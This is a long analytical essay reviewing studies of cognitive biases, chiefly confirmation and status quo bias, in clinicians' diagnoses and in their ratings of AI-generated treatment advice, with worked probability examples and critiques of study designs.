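Saposnik and colleagues linked biases to diagnostic inaccuracies in 36.5% to 77% of case scenarios, depending on the study. Seven studies had usable data on treatment, and five of them showed a link between biases and errors in therapy or management.

Five out of seven studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least two of the five were about personality. One compared doctors' attitudes to uncertainty with how often they ordered prostate cancer screening, and the review's text and table give opposite directions for the result. The other followed 94 obstetricians through 3,488 deliveries. Obstetricians with a higher tolerance of ambiguity used instruments in fewer births (11.8% against 16.4%), though the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for other factors. But their patients had more postpartum haemorrhages (9.7% against 6.5%).

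In a third, more relevant study, 32 anaesthesiology residents handled 38 simulated emergencies. The study found errors in about half of the emergencies, along with several biases, including confirmation bias and premature closure.

Only two of the 20 studies examined whether biases or traits affected patient outcomes. One was the obstetric study, and the other found that paediatricians' aversion to risk did not affect how many infants with bronchiolitis they admitted to hospital. Neither tested any of the five biases.

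Part of the link between bias and error also comes from how bias was defined. The software used by Crowley and colleagues recorded confirmation bias only when a pathologist entered an incorrect diagnosis and then added findings that supported it. Saposnik and colleagues report from this study that biases occurred in 52% of the incorrectly diagnosed cases and 21% of the correct ones, but the software's rules guarantee some of that difference.

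Saposnik and colleagues graded 12 of the 20 studies they reviewed as low quality, seven as moderate and one as high. These grades may underrate one-off vignette surveys, because the scale was built for observational studies that follow groups over time. A more serious problem is that no more than five of the studies used clinical guidelines to decide what counted as an error. Without guidelines or a similar standard, an "error" may be only a departure from what the researchers would have done.

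### Newer reviews and the trouble with names

The most thorough recent review, *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), is about surgeons. It includes 21 studies, 14 found by screening 20,520 titles and abstracts and seven that the search missed but experts supplied. About half of the 21 studies were surveys and six were experiments.

Confirmation bias was the most frequently studied bias, but the results of the seven studies were mixed. When orthopaedic surgeons received cases with a wrong referral diagnosis, confirmation bias appeared in 26.3% of their initial diagnoses and 19.5% of their final ones. A survey of 73 surgeons included a detail meant to provoke the same bias and found no effect. In one analysis of general surgery cases, premature closure was the bias most often associated with management errors, while another analysis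 found no association between premature closure and severe harm.

Reviews in neighbouring fields add little. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* lists 28 biases from 16 articles, but only nine of the articles were primary research and only two described prehospital care. *Decision making biases in the allied health professions* covers 149 studies, 77% of which reported at least one result that indicated bias. Most of those concerned stereotyping by sex, race or class, and only 12 tested confirmation bias.

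Adding up such counts is risky because researchers don't agree on what to count. Crowley and colleagues treat premature closure as another name for "search satisficing", which means stopping a search once something is found. Aylmore and colleagues list the two separately, so one hasty diagnosis could count once in the first study and twice in the second. They also found no accepted taxonomy that covered their 38 biases, so they devised their own, which classifies confirmation bias as a fault of memory.

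Medical writers have named more than a hundred cognitive biases. In *Clarifying the muddle*, the philosophers Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) argue that these are not all the same kind of thing, and sort them by their effects in a given setting. Some are shortcuts that usually lead to the truth, some lead to useful action even when the conclusion is wrong, and some do neither. The same habit can fall into different groups in different settings.

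### When shortcuts work

In one of their examples, a doctor must decide whether a patient needs the coronary care unit. She looks first for a particular abnormality on the electrocardiogram, then for chest pain, then for any of five other predictors. At each step she looks for confirmation of a heart attack, which fits a broad definition of confirmation bias. This method is also a quick and reliable way to find the patients who need urgent care.

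Crowley and colleagues offer some evidence for this defence. Their software distinguished appropriate from biased anchoring, and the pathologists used anchoring appropriately at least as often as they misused it.

According to Amoretti and Lalumera, shortcuts are reliable where patterns are stable, information is accurate and unusual cases are rare. Those conditions often hold in a dermatologist's clinic, but they are less likely to hold in a study like Sengupta and Panda's, which used deliberately difficult cases, or when a rater judges an unconventional plan they have never seen tried.

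Mental shortcuts are also harder to defend on practical grounds when a doctor is only rating a recommendation, because stopping early saves only the doctor's own time. Amoretti and Lalumera accept premature closure when a suspected heart attack already calls for urgent action, but their reason is that the patient could die if the doctor keeps deliberating.

But their approach makes bias hard to measure. If a habit counts as a heuristic when it works and a bias when it fails, researchers must know whether an unfamiliar plan was good before they can classify a doctor's low score for it.

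### Finding bias after the fact

People find bias too easily in a decision they know turned out badly. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight accounts of how a doctor had worked up a case, along with a list of biases to look for. The physicians found an average of 3.45 biases per case when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.75 when it implied a correct one. Their agreement on which biases were present was at or barely above chance (0.000 to 0.044).

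This weakens Aylmore and colleagues' two general surgery analyses, since both covered cases with complications. It also applies to the dermatology study, because Sengupta and Panda proposed the five biases to explain scores they had already seen. A list of biases can explain almost any disappointing score, and they could have suggested automation bias just as easily if the doctors had preferred o3.

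### Deciding and scoring

Nearly all the studies in these reviews examined doctors making their own decisions. A doctor making a decision has to gather information, think of options, choose one and live with the result, while a rater only scores a finished plan. Some of the biases have no obvious equivalent in rating. For instance, the software that detected anchoring in pathologists required a sequence of hypothesis, new findings and diagnosis, which a single score out of 10 doesn't record.

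A doctor who is biased when choosing treatments may not be biased when scoring them. For example, a doctor who prescribes the older of two equally good drugs out of habit might still give plans for both drugs the same score, because scoring one does not require her to reject the other. A doctor might also score the newer drug lower but prescribe it after a patient explains why he wants it.

Berthet gives the medical research only a middling grade because vignettes may not reflect what doctors do with real patients. That limitation matters less for ratings of AI advice, because doctors often give those ratings on vignettes too, with no patient present and no consequences. The larger gap for this purpose is that doctors in the research were not scoring another person's plan.

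The few studies that asked doctors to judge someone else's work mostly tested other biases. In one that Saposnik and colleagues include, a good outcome raised 587 emergency physicians' ratings of care more than a bad outcome lowered them. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* also found that knowing the outcome affected doctors' judgement of past cases. An AI plan that nobody has carried out has no outcome to distort its rating, but raters may still be influenced by outcomes when a test uses old cases whose outcomes they know.

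The table combines the studies of doctors reviewed by Saposnik and colleagues with the studies of surgeons reviewed by Aylmore and colleagues. The brackets list the two reviews in that order. Aylmore and colleagues most often graded the studies they reviewed as having a moderate risk of bias.

| Bias | Studies of clinicians | Diagnosis or treatment | Quality | Did doctors rate someone else's plan? |
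|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 10 (3 + 7) | Both | The first three low; surgical studies mixed | No |
| Status quo bias | None by that name; a few on omission bias | Treatment, for omission bias | Low where graded individually | No |
| Survivorship bias | None | None | None | No |
| Framing | 8 (5 + 3) | Mostly treatment | Low for the three named in the first review's table; the surgical studies were surveys | No, but in one study doctors rated a hypothetical new drug |
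| Premature closure | 3 (1 + 2), or 4 with search satisficing in pathologists | Both | Low in the first review; the surgical analyses are open to hindsight | No |

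## Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias means seeking or weighing evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. For example, suppose a doctor who usually orders a biopsy for a lung nodule is asked to score an AI plan that starts with a scan. She might look up only the trials that support biopsy, or read all the trials but criticise only those that favour the scan. Either habit would make her score the plan too low. In experiments, clinicians tend to prefer advice that matches their own view, though much of that preference is reasonable. Confirmation bias also raises the AI's score when the doctor already believes what it claims.

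### How it differs from anchoring

Anchoring also keeps people close to their first opinion, but an anchored doctor underweights later evidence whichever side it supports. Suppose the doctor thinks biopsy is twice as likely as the scan to be the better first step, a probability of 67%. She then reads a trial whose result would be four times as likely if the option it favours were the better one. The table gives her probability for biopsy after she reads the trial. Each biased doctor treats the evidence she underweights as if the result were only twice as likely, not four times.

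| Doctor | Belief in biopsy if the trial favours the scan | Belief in biopsy if the trial favours biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 33% | 89% |
| Anchored | 50% | 80% |
| Confirmation bias | 50% | 89% |

A trial that favours the scan leaves both biased doctors at 50%, so an experiment that gives doctors only opposing evidence can't distinguish the two biases. The experiment also has to measure how doctors respond to evidence that supports their view.

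Doctors are sometimes right to treat evidence unevenly. A result that contradicts a well-supported belief is more likely to be wrong than one that fits it, so it makes sense to check it more carefully. Similar reasoning applies to advice.

### Why agreement counts in the AI's favour

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a doctor and an AI each answer such questions correctly 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the doctor is wrong. Over 100 questions, one would expect:

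- both right: 64
- only the doctor right: 16
- only the AI right: 16
- both wrong: 4

They agree on 68 questions and the AI is right on 64 of them:

$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.94.$$

The doctor and the AI disagree on 32 questions, and the AI is right on 16 of them (50%). If the doctor has nothing else to go on and scores each answer by its chance of being right, she should give 9.4 out of 10 when the AI agrees with her and 5 when it doesn't, so the 4.4-point gap is not a bias.

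Giving the disagreeing answer a 2 would be a mistake, because that score would be correct only if the doctor were right about 94% of the time. A low score doesn't establish confirmation bias, since a doctor who simply overrates her own accuracy could also give a 2. The bias lies in how she treats further evidence. If the AI cites a trial and she dismisses it because she dislikes the conclusion, she has counted her own opinion twice, once in lowering the score to 5 and again in judging the trial.

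The 94% figure depends on the doctor's and the AI's errors being independent, which is doubtful for an AI that learned medicine from what doctors wrote. If both were wrong on 10 questions in 100 instead of 4, with each still right 80% of the time, the AI would be right in 87.5% of agreements. Having more than two possible answers raises the percentage, because two independent mistakes are then less likely to match. With five options and independent errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the AI would be right in 98% of agreements and 46% of disagreements.

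This matters for Sengupta and Panda's dermatology experiment, where every doctor wrote a plan for each case before scoring the others. A doctor had good reason to give higher scores to plans that resembled his own, so finding that pattern in the individual scores would not be enough to show confirmation bias.

### How doctors look for evidence

*Confirmation bias* (Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, 2011) tested how doctors search for information by giving 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students the case of a 65-year-old man who had apparently overdosed on sleeping pills. The correct diagnosis was Alzheimer's disease, but the opening description pointed to severe depression, and 97% of the psychiatrists chose depression at first. Participants then saw 12 short summaries, six for each diagnosis, and could ask for the full details behind as many as they liked. The summaries were about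 equally persuasive for both diagnoses, but the details strongly favoured Alzheimer's.

A search counted as confirmatory if it included at least one more item supporting the first diagnosis than opposing it. 13% of the psychiatrists and 25% of the students searched this way. Among psychiatrists, 70% of those with a confirmatory search ended with the wrong diagnosis, compared with 47% of those with a balanced search and 27% of those who asked mostly for opposing items.

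This is weak evidence that psychiatrists in general are prone to confirmation bias. Thirty-three psychiatrists searched mostly for evidence against their first diagnosis and ten searched mostly for evidence supporting it, whereas the two kinds of search would have been about equally common if they had picked items at random. Less experienced psychiatrists were more likely to search for confirmation, though the correlation was modest (−0.30).

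The study's design partly explains the link with wrong diagnoses. Nearly all the participants began with the wrong diagnosis and the case details favoured the other one, so reading more of the opposing information was likely to help. Mendel and colleagues acknowledge that the same habit could lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. Psychiatrists who already doubted that the man was depressed may also have asked for more information about Alzheimer's, in which case their doubt would explain both the search and the better result. The 70% figure is also based on a small group, seven people out of ten.

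The diagnosis affected treatment. Of the psychiatrists who settled on Alzheimer's, 93% recommended an anti-dementia drug, while none of those who stayed with a diagnosis of depression did.

Doctors who rate AI advice as quickly as those in the study by Feng and colleagues have little time to look up trials. If confirmation bias affects their ratings, it probably does so mainly through how they weigh the information the AI gives them.

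### Advice that matches the clinician's view

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases with recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted the recommendations more, and were more willing to accept them, when the advice matched their initial diagnosis. Those who reported greater expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their judgement.

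Unbiased clinicians would show the same pattern that Bashkirova and Krpan interpret as confirmation bias. Even the experts' scepticism would be reasonable if the people who claimed more expertise really were more accurate. If the doctor in the earlier example were right 90% of the time and the AI still 80%, the AI would be right in only 31% of their disagreements.

A better test would record a doctor's view before and after she receives advice of known accuracy, and compare how much her view changed with how much that accuracy justifies. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a survey experiment that used much of this design. In it, 372 Danish primary care physicians made decisions about urinary tract infections before and after receiving a diagnostic signal, whose accuracy was held constant.

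Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, measured how much weight experts give to an AI's numerical estimates. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The main analysis covered cases where the final estimate was more than five percentage points off.

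Rosbach and colleagues found that the further the AI's estimate was from the expert's initial estimate, the further the expert's final answer was from the AI's. For each extra point of initial distance, about 0.61 points remained at the end. The researchers recognise that this does not establish confirmation bias. An expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate would produce the same slope of 0.61.

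They therefore estimated the weight experts gave the AI's advice separately for cases where the AI was close to the expert's flawed first estimate and cases where it was far away, with 15 percentage points as the dividing line. The weight was 0.60 in the close cases and 0.43 in the distant ones. Average confidence was also higher in the close cases (3.87 against 3.24 on a five-point scale), even though both the expert and the AI were wrong.

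Rosbach and colleagues consider this proof of confirmation bias, but that conclusion seems too strong. In the close group, they kept only cases where the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and they applied no such filter to the distant group. Selecting cases partly by the final estimate can change the apparent weights. The influences of two nearly identical estimates are also hard to separate. On a simpler measure of reliance, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, the groups differed only slightly, at 0.55 and 0.49. Finally, giving less weight to an estimate far from one's own can be sensible, because such an estimate is more likely to be a machine error.

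The study also tested time pressure by putting a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Under the countdown, reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55, while the link between closeness and acceptance weakened. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias may dominate when experts are rushed. If that also holds for ratings, hurried raters may defend their own views less and be more likely to accept a bad plan.

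False confirmation occurs when an AI repeats a doctor's mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenbacke on the risk of recurring ear infections, in which almost no physician changed a wrong answer after the AI had agreed with it. Such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. That share doesn't measure bias, because false confirmation would account for all remaining errors if doctors settled every disagreement correctly. It is still a serious problem for ratings, because a rater will tend to give high marks to a plan that contains her own mistake, and the mistake can't be detected from the score.

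### Do clinicians reject good advice?

Confirmation bias should also make clinicians reject correct advice that contradicts their own judgment. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 ear images, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI's diagnosis shown. The AI chose the correct main diagnosis from three options for 95 of the images. Without help, the professors were right 78.7% of the time, the senior residents 65.0% and the junior residents 54.4%.

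The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. The table shows what they did in those cases when they saw the AI's answer.

| Clinicians | Disagreements | Accepted the AI's diagnosis | Correct after accepting | Correct after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 76 | 65.8% | 96.0% | 42.3% |
| 5 senior residents | 187 | 84.0% | 96.8% | 46.7% |
| 5 junior residents | 236 | 79.7% | 95.2% | 16.7% |
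| All | 499 | 79.2% | 95.9% | 31.7% |

The clinicians were right in only 31.7% of the cases where they rejected the AI's diagnosis. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 62% to 66% of those cases (with three options, both could be wrong) and in about 89% of all the disagreements. The clinicians were right in 83% of the disagreements, so they would have been right more often if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

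The doctors accepted the AI's answer far more readily when it was correct, so their doubts had some value. The professors accepted its answers least often but lost little accuracy by doing so. In their 76 disagreements with the AI, it was right in 61 or 62 and their final diagnoses were right in 59. The junior residents had much less reason to trust their own judgment over the AI's, since they were right in only eight of the 48 cases where they rejected its answer.

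The clinicians relied on this AI somewhat too little, but the study can't show that confirmation bias was the reason. Nobody recorded why they rejected a diagnosis, and overconfidence or distrust of AI could have had the same effect. The AI also gave no probability or explanation that might have helped them decide when to trust it.

Noise also affects the figures. In 33 readings, clinicians who had first agreed with a correct AI diagnosis gave a wrong one three months later, even though they could see the AI's correct answer. Yi and colleagues think this probably reflects the clinicians' own inconsistency. Similarly, some apparent acceptances of the AI's answer may be changes the clinician would have made anyway. The median reading took three seconds. The researchers used the diagnosis agreed on by two ear specialists as the reference standard and excluded images on which they disagreed,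 so clinicians might have better grounds for rejecting the AI on harder cases.

### Confirmation in treatment decisions

Treatment decisions often lack a correct answer of this kind. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied how intensive care clinicians use AI when treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own tissues. They observed six care teams and then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while planning treatment for four complex patients. Three of the cases included AI information, such as a risk score, the treatments that similar patients had received or a recommended plan.

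Physicians who agreed with the AI usually did so because it matched an assessment or plan they already had, and the match made them more confident. One said that seeing most clinicians make the same choice "gives me a little reassurance". That information describes common practice rather than what works best, so it is weaker support than it may feel like (a preference for common practice is a separate bias). Physicians rejected the AI's plans very often. They rarely accepted advice that contradicted their first assessment, and did so only after something surprising in the AI's output led them to a new line of thought.

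For one patient with possible liver failure, the AI favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A physician who disagreed looked for reasons to give vasopressors and came up with a kidney complication of liver disease that supported using them. This could be confirmation bias, since the physician was looking for reasons on one side, but it could equally be that the physician noticed something the AI had missed. The study did not measure which decisions were better, and the clinicians who treated the real patient gave some fluid and no vasopressor, which matches neither plan.

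Other physicians were open to the AI's suggestions. For a patient who may have had too much fluid in his body, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) in the AI's output considered starting them, and nine did. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an AI can lead physicians to consider a new option even when they often reject its recommendations.

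In the interviews, clinicians preferred the AI to validate what they were doing, rather than offer new ideas, when guidelines largely settled the decision. If raters feel the same way, an AI could get a high usefulness score just by repeating the plan they already had in mind.

### When the AI's claim is the prior belief

In all these studies, the belief that clinicians might protect was their own. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested what happens when the belief comes from an AI. In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

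The classification was wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, it raised the recovery rate from 20% to 70%. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians scored the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct score was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| Experiment | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Average effectiveness score | Correct score |
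|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (105 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 (105 physicians) | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 (118 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 (118 physicians) | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians kept treating mainly the patients the AI had labelled as sensitive, and they concluded that the drug worked better in them. Vinas and colleagues name confirmation bias as one likely mechanism, together with automation bias and a general tendency to see causes where there are none. The physicians skewed the evidence they saw by giving the drug mostly to patients they expected it to help. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 11 of the others. The recovery rate was 70% in both groups, which produces about 16 recoveries after treatment in the first group and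 eight in the second, so a physician who counts successes will think the label was right.

Physicians who used the drug less on the "less sensitive" patients tended to score it lower for those patients (correlations of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second). This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because doubts about the drug could also have led physicians to use it less.

Confirmation bias can favour the AI. A rater who starts by believing a treatment plan, and then checks only the trials it cites, would give a wrong but convincing plan too high a score. The same bias would lead a doctor committed to usual care to give a good but unfamiliar plan too low a score.

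The experiments have no comparison group without the AI's labels, so they can't show how much of the effect depends on AI, but probably little of it does. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using a classification that wasn't presented as an AI's. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their general attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

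Vinas and colleagues also concede that it may have been reasonable to defer to the AI, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody told them that the system was untested. The evidence against the labels was also weaker than it looks, because so few patients were treated. The difference between the two groups' recovery rates has a standard error of roughly 14 percentage points in the first experiment and 17 in the second. A physician who began by trusting the AI could not rule out a real difference of 20 points, about the size of the gap in the scores.

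The scores for the useless drug are harder to excuse. The average physician in the second experiment treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and both groups recovered equally often. That is enough evidence to rule out a very effective drug, yet the scores were almost the same as in the first experiment, where the drug worked. Some physicians may have misunderstood the question and reported the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% in both experiments and close to their scores for the "highly sensitive" group. This would explain the high scores, but not why physicians rated the drug 20 points higher for patients the AI had labelled as sensitive.

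## Status quo bias

Status quo bias means preferring an option because it is the current or usual one. Unlike confirmation bias, it can affect a doctor who has no opinion of a treatment and knows only that her department doesn't use it. In experiments, experts have given lower scores to an unorthodox therapy and to highly novel research, but the researchers could not show that either deserved higher scores. A more certain problem arises when researchers grade an AI by how often it agrees with doctors, because every departure from usual care then lowers its score.

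### The original experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, define the status quo as doing nothing or keeping to one's current or previous decision. They count following customary company policy as an example, and a doctor who follows her department's routine is doing something similar.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students in economics classes a questionnaire about decisions such as how to invest an inheritance. In the neutral version of the inheritance question, the student inherits money and chooses among four investments. In the other versions, much of the inheritance is already in one of the four, and the student can keep it there or move it at no significant cost. Each student saw only one version. All versions offered the same investments, so if students chose one more often when they already held it, holding it must be the reason.

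Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias across a range of decisions. Extrapolating from their results, they estimate that if two options are equally popular when neither is the status quo, making one the status quo raises its share of choices from 50% to 59%. With four equally popular options, the estimated rise is from 25% to 38.5%. The bias was weaker when people had a strong preference. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions with 627 Americans and found strong support for the bias in three.

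Most of the students were unaware of the effect. When they heard about it afterwards, they accepted the general pattern but doubted that they had shown it themselves. Asking doctors to explain a low score is therefore unlikely to reveal the bias. Hiding who wrote a plan doesn't remove the bias, because raters can still tell from the treatment whether the plan is customary.

### Other reasons to prefer usual care

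If a department always starts with a biopsy for a lung nodule and an AI recommends a PET scan first, status quo bias is only one of several things that could affect a doctor's rating of the recommendation.

| Influence on the doctor | Effect on the score for the scan-first plan | Is it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | Lower, but higher if scanning first were the custom | Yes |
| Omission bias (harm from acting seems worse than equal harm from not acting) | Probably higher, because the scan postpones an invasive procedure | Yes, if the score is meant to reflect the patient's outcome |
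| Loss aversion (losses count for more than equal gains) | Lower if she thinks mainly of the delay, higher if she thinks mainly of biopsy complications | Debatable, since some patients also fear losses more |
| Fear of liability | Lower if a departure from custom would be harder to defend in court | Yes, if the question is how good the plan is for the patient |
| Switching costs | Lower if the hospital would have to reorganise to provide the scans | No, if the question is what this hospital should do |

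Loss aversion can cause status quo bias, because people who take the present arrangement as their starting point give more weight to what they would lose by changing it than to what they would gain. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in questions that mentioned no gains or losses, such as the choice of a car's colour, so loss aversion can't be the whole explanation. They suggest regret as another cause, because people feel worse about a bad result when it follows a new action than when it follows inaction.

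Fear of liability is similar to regret but concerns a real consequence. Nobody can sue a doctor for the score she gives in a study, so this fear should influence her ratings less than her decisions on the ward. It could still affect her score if she judges a plan by imagining whether she would sign it.

Switching costs include the effort of thinking through a decision. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that it can be rational to analyse a decision once and then keep to the result unless something important changes. A rater with two minutes per case may be doing this when she trusts her department's routine.

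### The case for caution

A doctor who marks down unconventional plans could defend herself with this argument:

- Most departures from usual care are not improvements.
- Usual care has a known safety record.
- A plan is useful only if patients can get the treatment and staff know how to give it.
- So an unconventional plan deserves a lower score than a conventional one that looks equally good on paper.

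The claim that most departures are not improvements has more force than it may seem to. Imagine 100 unconventional plans, of which 20 are better than usual care. A reviewer looks for promising signs, such as a plausible mechanism or a favourable early trial. She finds them in 70% of the better plans and in 20% of the rest, so 14 better plans and 16 others look promising:

$$P(\text{better} \mid \text{promising}) = \frac{0.7 \times 20}{0.7 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 80} = \frac{14}{30} \approx 47\%.$$

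Slightly more than half of even the promising plans would then be no improvement. A reviewer who accepted all 30 would adopt 16 plans that are no better than usual care, and some of them might be worse.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 20% of unconventional plans are better. If only 10% were better, a promising one would be better 28% of the time, and if 30% were, it would be better 60% of the time. The break-even point is about 22%, so a reviewer with a slightly more favourable view of the AI could reasonably reach the opposite verdict.

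The right percentage also depends on what "unconventional" means. If one hospital always starts with a biopsy and another always starts with a scan, each hospital's routine is unconventional at the other. Unless their patients or facilities differ, the two routines can't each be worse than the other. A plan that is standard elsewhere therefore deserves a better starting estimate than one nobody has tried. Sengupta and Panda think o3 proposed drugs that were new to India but supported by international literature, and those drugs would deserve the better estimate.

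The score a plan should get depends on how much better or worse it might be, as well as on its 47% chance of being better. If the 14 better plans would each improve care by three points and the other 16 would each make it worse by one, adopting all 30 would gain an average of about 0.9 points. If the better plans would each improve care by only one point and the others would each make it worse by three, adopting all 30 would lose an average of about 1.1 points. Doctors are therefore right to score cautiously if they expect a worse plan to do more harm than a better plan would do good.

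The reviewer would be wrong to ignore the promising signs and give all the plans the same low score. Plans with these signs have a 47% chance of being better than usual care, compared with 9% (six of 70) for plans without them.

A long safety record is a sound reason to favor an established treatment when the concern is rare harms. If 300 patients have taken a drug and none has had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval is roughly three divided by the number of patients). After 30,000 patients without a reaction, that limit falls to 0.01%. But a long record can also show harms that are a reason to depart from common practice. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, give the example of low-back pain, for which primary care doctors overuse opioids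 and underuse safer, more effective drugs.

Whether patients can get a treatment matters if a hospital will use the rating to decide what to do, but much less if the rating is meant to measure an AI's medical knowledge. A single overall score combines availability with medical knowledge, so a developer who sees a low score can't tell whether to correct the model or give it a list of the drugs the hospital stocks.

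### A test for the bias

To test for the bias, one could ask two groups of doctors to rate the scan-first plan, giving both the same summary of the trials. One group would read that the hospital normally starts with a scan, and the other that it normally starts with a biopsy. If the groups are large and doctors are assigned to them at random, a difference in average scores is an effect of what they read about the hospital's usual practice.

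But the label may also carry information. If a department has done something for years, its doctors presumably had a reason, and they have probably become good at it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser acknowledge this problem with one of their questions, about a safety budget. The students knew so little about the options that they could sensibly have assumed someone had chosen the existing budget with care. A fair test would rule out such inferences, for example by stating that the department's routine began because a donor paid for the equipment and that its staff are equally skilled at both procedures.

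Interviews are a poor way to identify status quo bias because doctors often give several reasons at once. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 interview-based and similar studies of clinicians using AI. It quotes an intensive care physician who dismissed an AI's advice by saying "I've never ordered such a small dose of fluids" and compared it to sprinkling water on the patient. The first remark is about custom, but the comparison suggests a medical objection, that the dose was too small to have any effect. Clinicians in several of the studies also said that the AI lacked information they had from the bedside, which is a good reason to overrule it.

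### Do reviewers mark down unorthodox work?

Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) ran a similar test in *A randomized controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy*. They wrote two versions of a short report on an obesity treatment, identical except that the treatment was orthodox in one and unconventional in the other. They then randomly assigned 398 expert reviewers to assess one version or the other for publication.

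According to Geoff Watts in *Times Higher Education*, the reviewers received a report of a fictitious but methodologically sound placebo-controlled trial of an appetite suppressant. The orthodox version named the drug as hydroxycitrate, and the unconventional version named it as homeopathic sulphur. The reviewers believed the paper was real because the request came on the notepaper of a journal that Garrow edited.

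Reviewers rated the homeopathic version significantly lower for overall importance. Their scores on eight specific aspects, including methodology and reliability, did not differ significantly between the two versions. Resch and colleagues concluded that reviewers in this setting were biased against the unconventional therapy. Garrow told Watts he was surprised that the gap in the overall ratings was so small.

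Green objected in *Biased Reviewers?* that the researchers had not considered whether the unconventional treatment was scientifically plausible. The objection is serious because homeopathic remedies are often so dilute that little or none of the original substance remains. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one when none exists. If a reviewer thinks beforehand that a drug has a 30% chance of working, a positive trial should raise her estimate to 87%. If she gives homeopathic sulphur a 1% chance, the same result should raise her estimate to only 14%. An unbiased reviewer would therefore find the sulphur report much less convincing, even though its methods are the same.

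However, a low prior does not fully explain the scores. Reviewers who doubted the result should have rated the homeopathic report as less reliable, but Resch and colleagues found no significant difference in the reliability ratings. The scale for importance also started at "trivial even if true", which seems to mean that reviewers were supposed to set their doubts aside. If homeopathic sulphur really did suppress appetite, that would be a more important discovery than another appetite-suppressing drug. But reviewers may not have read the scale so literally, and may simply have expressed their doubts about the therapy through the importance score, the only one based on a general opinion.

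The experiment is a reason for caution about overall scores, such as the single 0-to-10 rating in the dermatology study, because a general dislike, justified or not, can lower them without affecting specific scores. The effect would probably differ in size for an AI plan that uses an unfamiliar drug supported by good trials, since such a plan is far more plausible than homeopathy.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied ideas that were new rather than implausible. A US medical school invited short research proposals on diseases of the hormone system and received 150. Each of 142 accomplished medical researchers rated the likely impact of about 15 proposals from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores in total. The school assigned the proposals at random and hid the applicants' names.

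To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated what fraction of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. They ranked the proposals by that fraction and estimated that scores dropped by 2.67 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel, with a standard error of 0.64. The estimate comes from the 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, where the researchers had enough data on the applicants to adjust for their publication records and other differences.

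Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty for novelty. This suggests that evaluators wanted something new but disliked radical departures. In an earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), a proposal that was one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower on average. Doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty.

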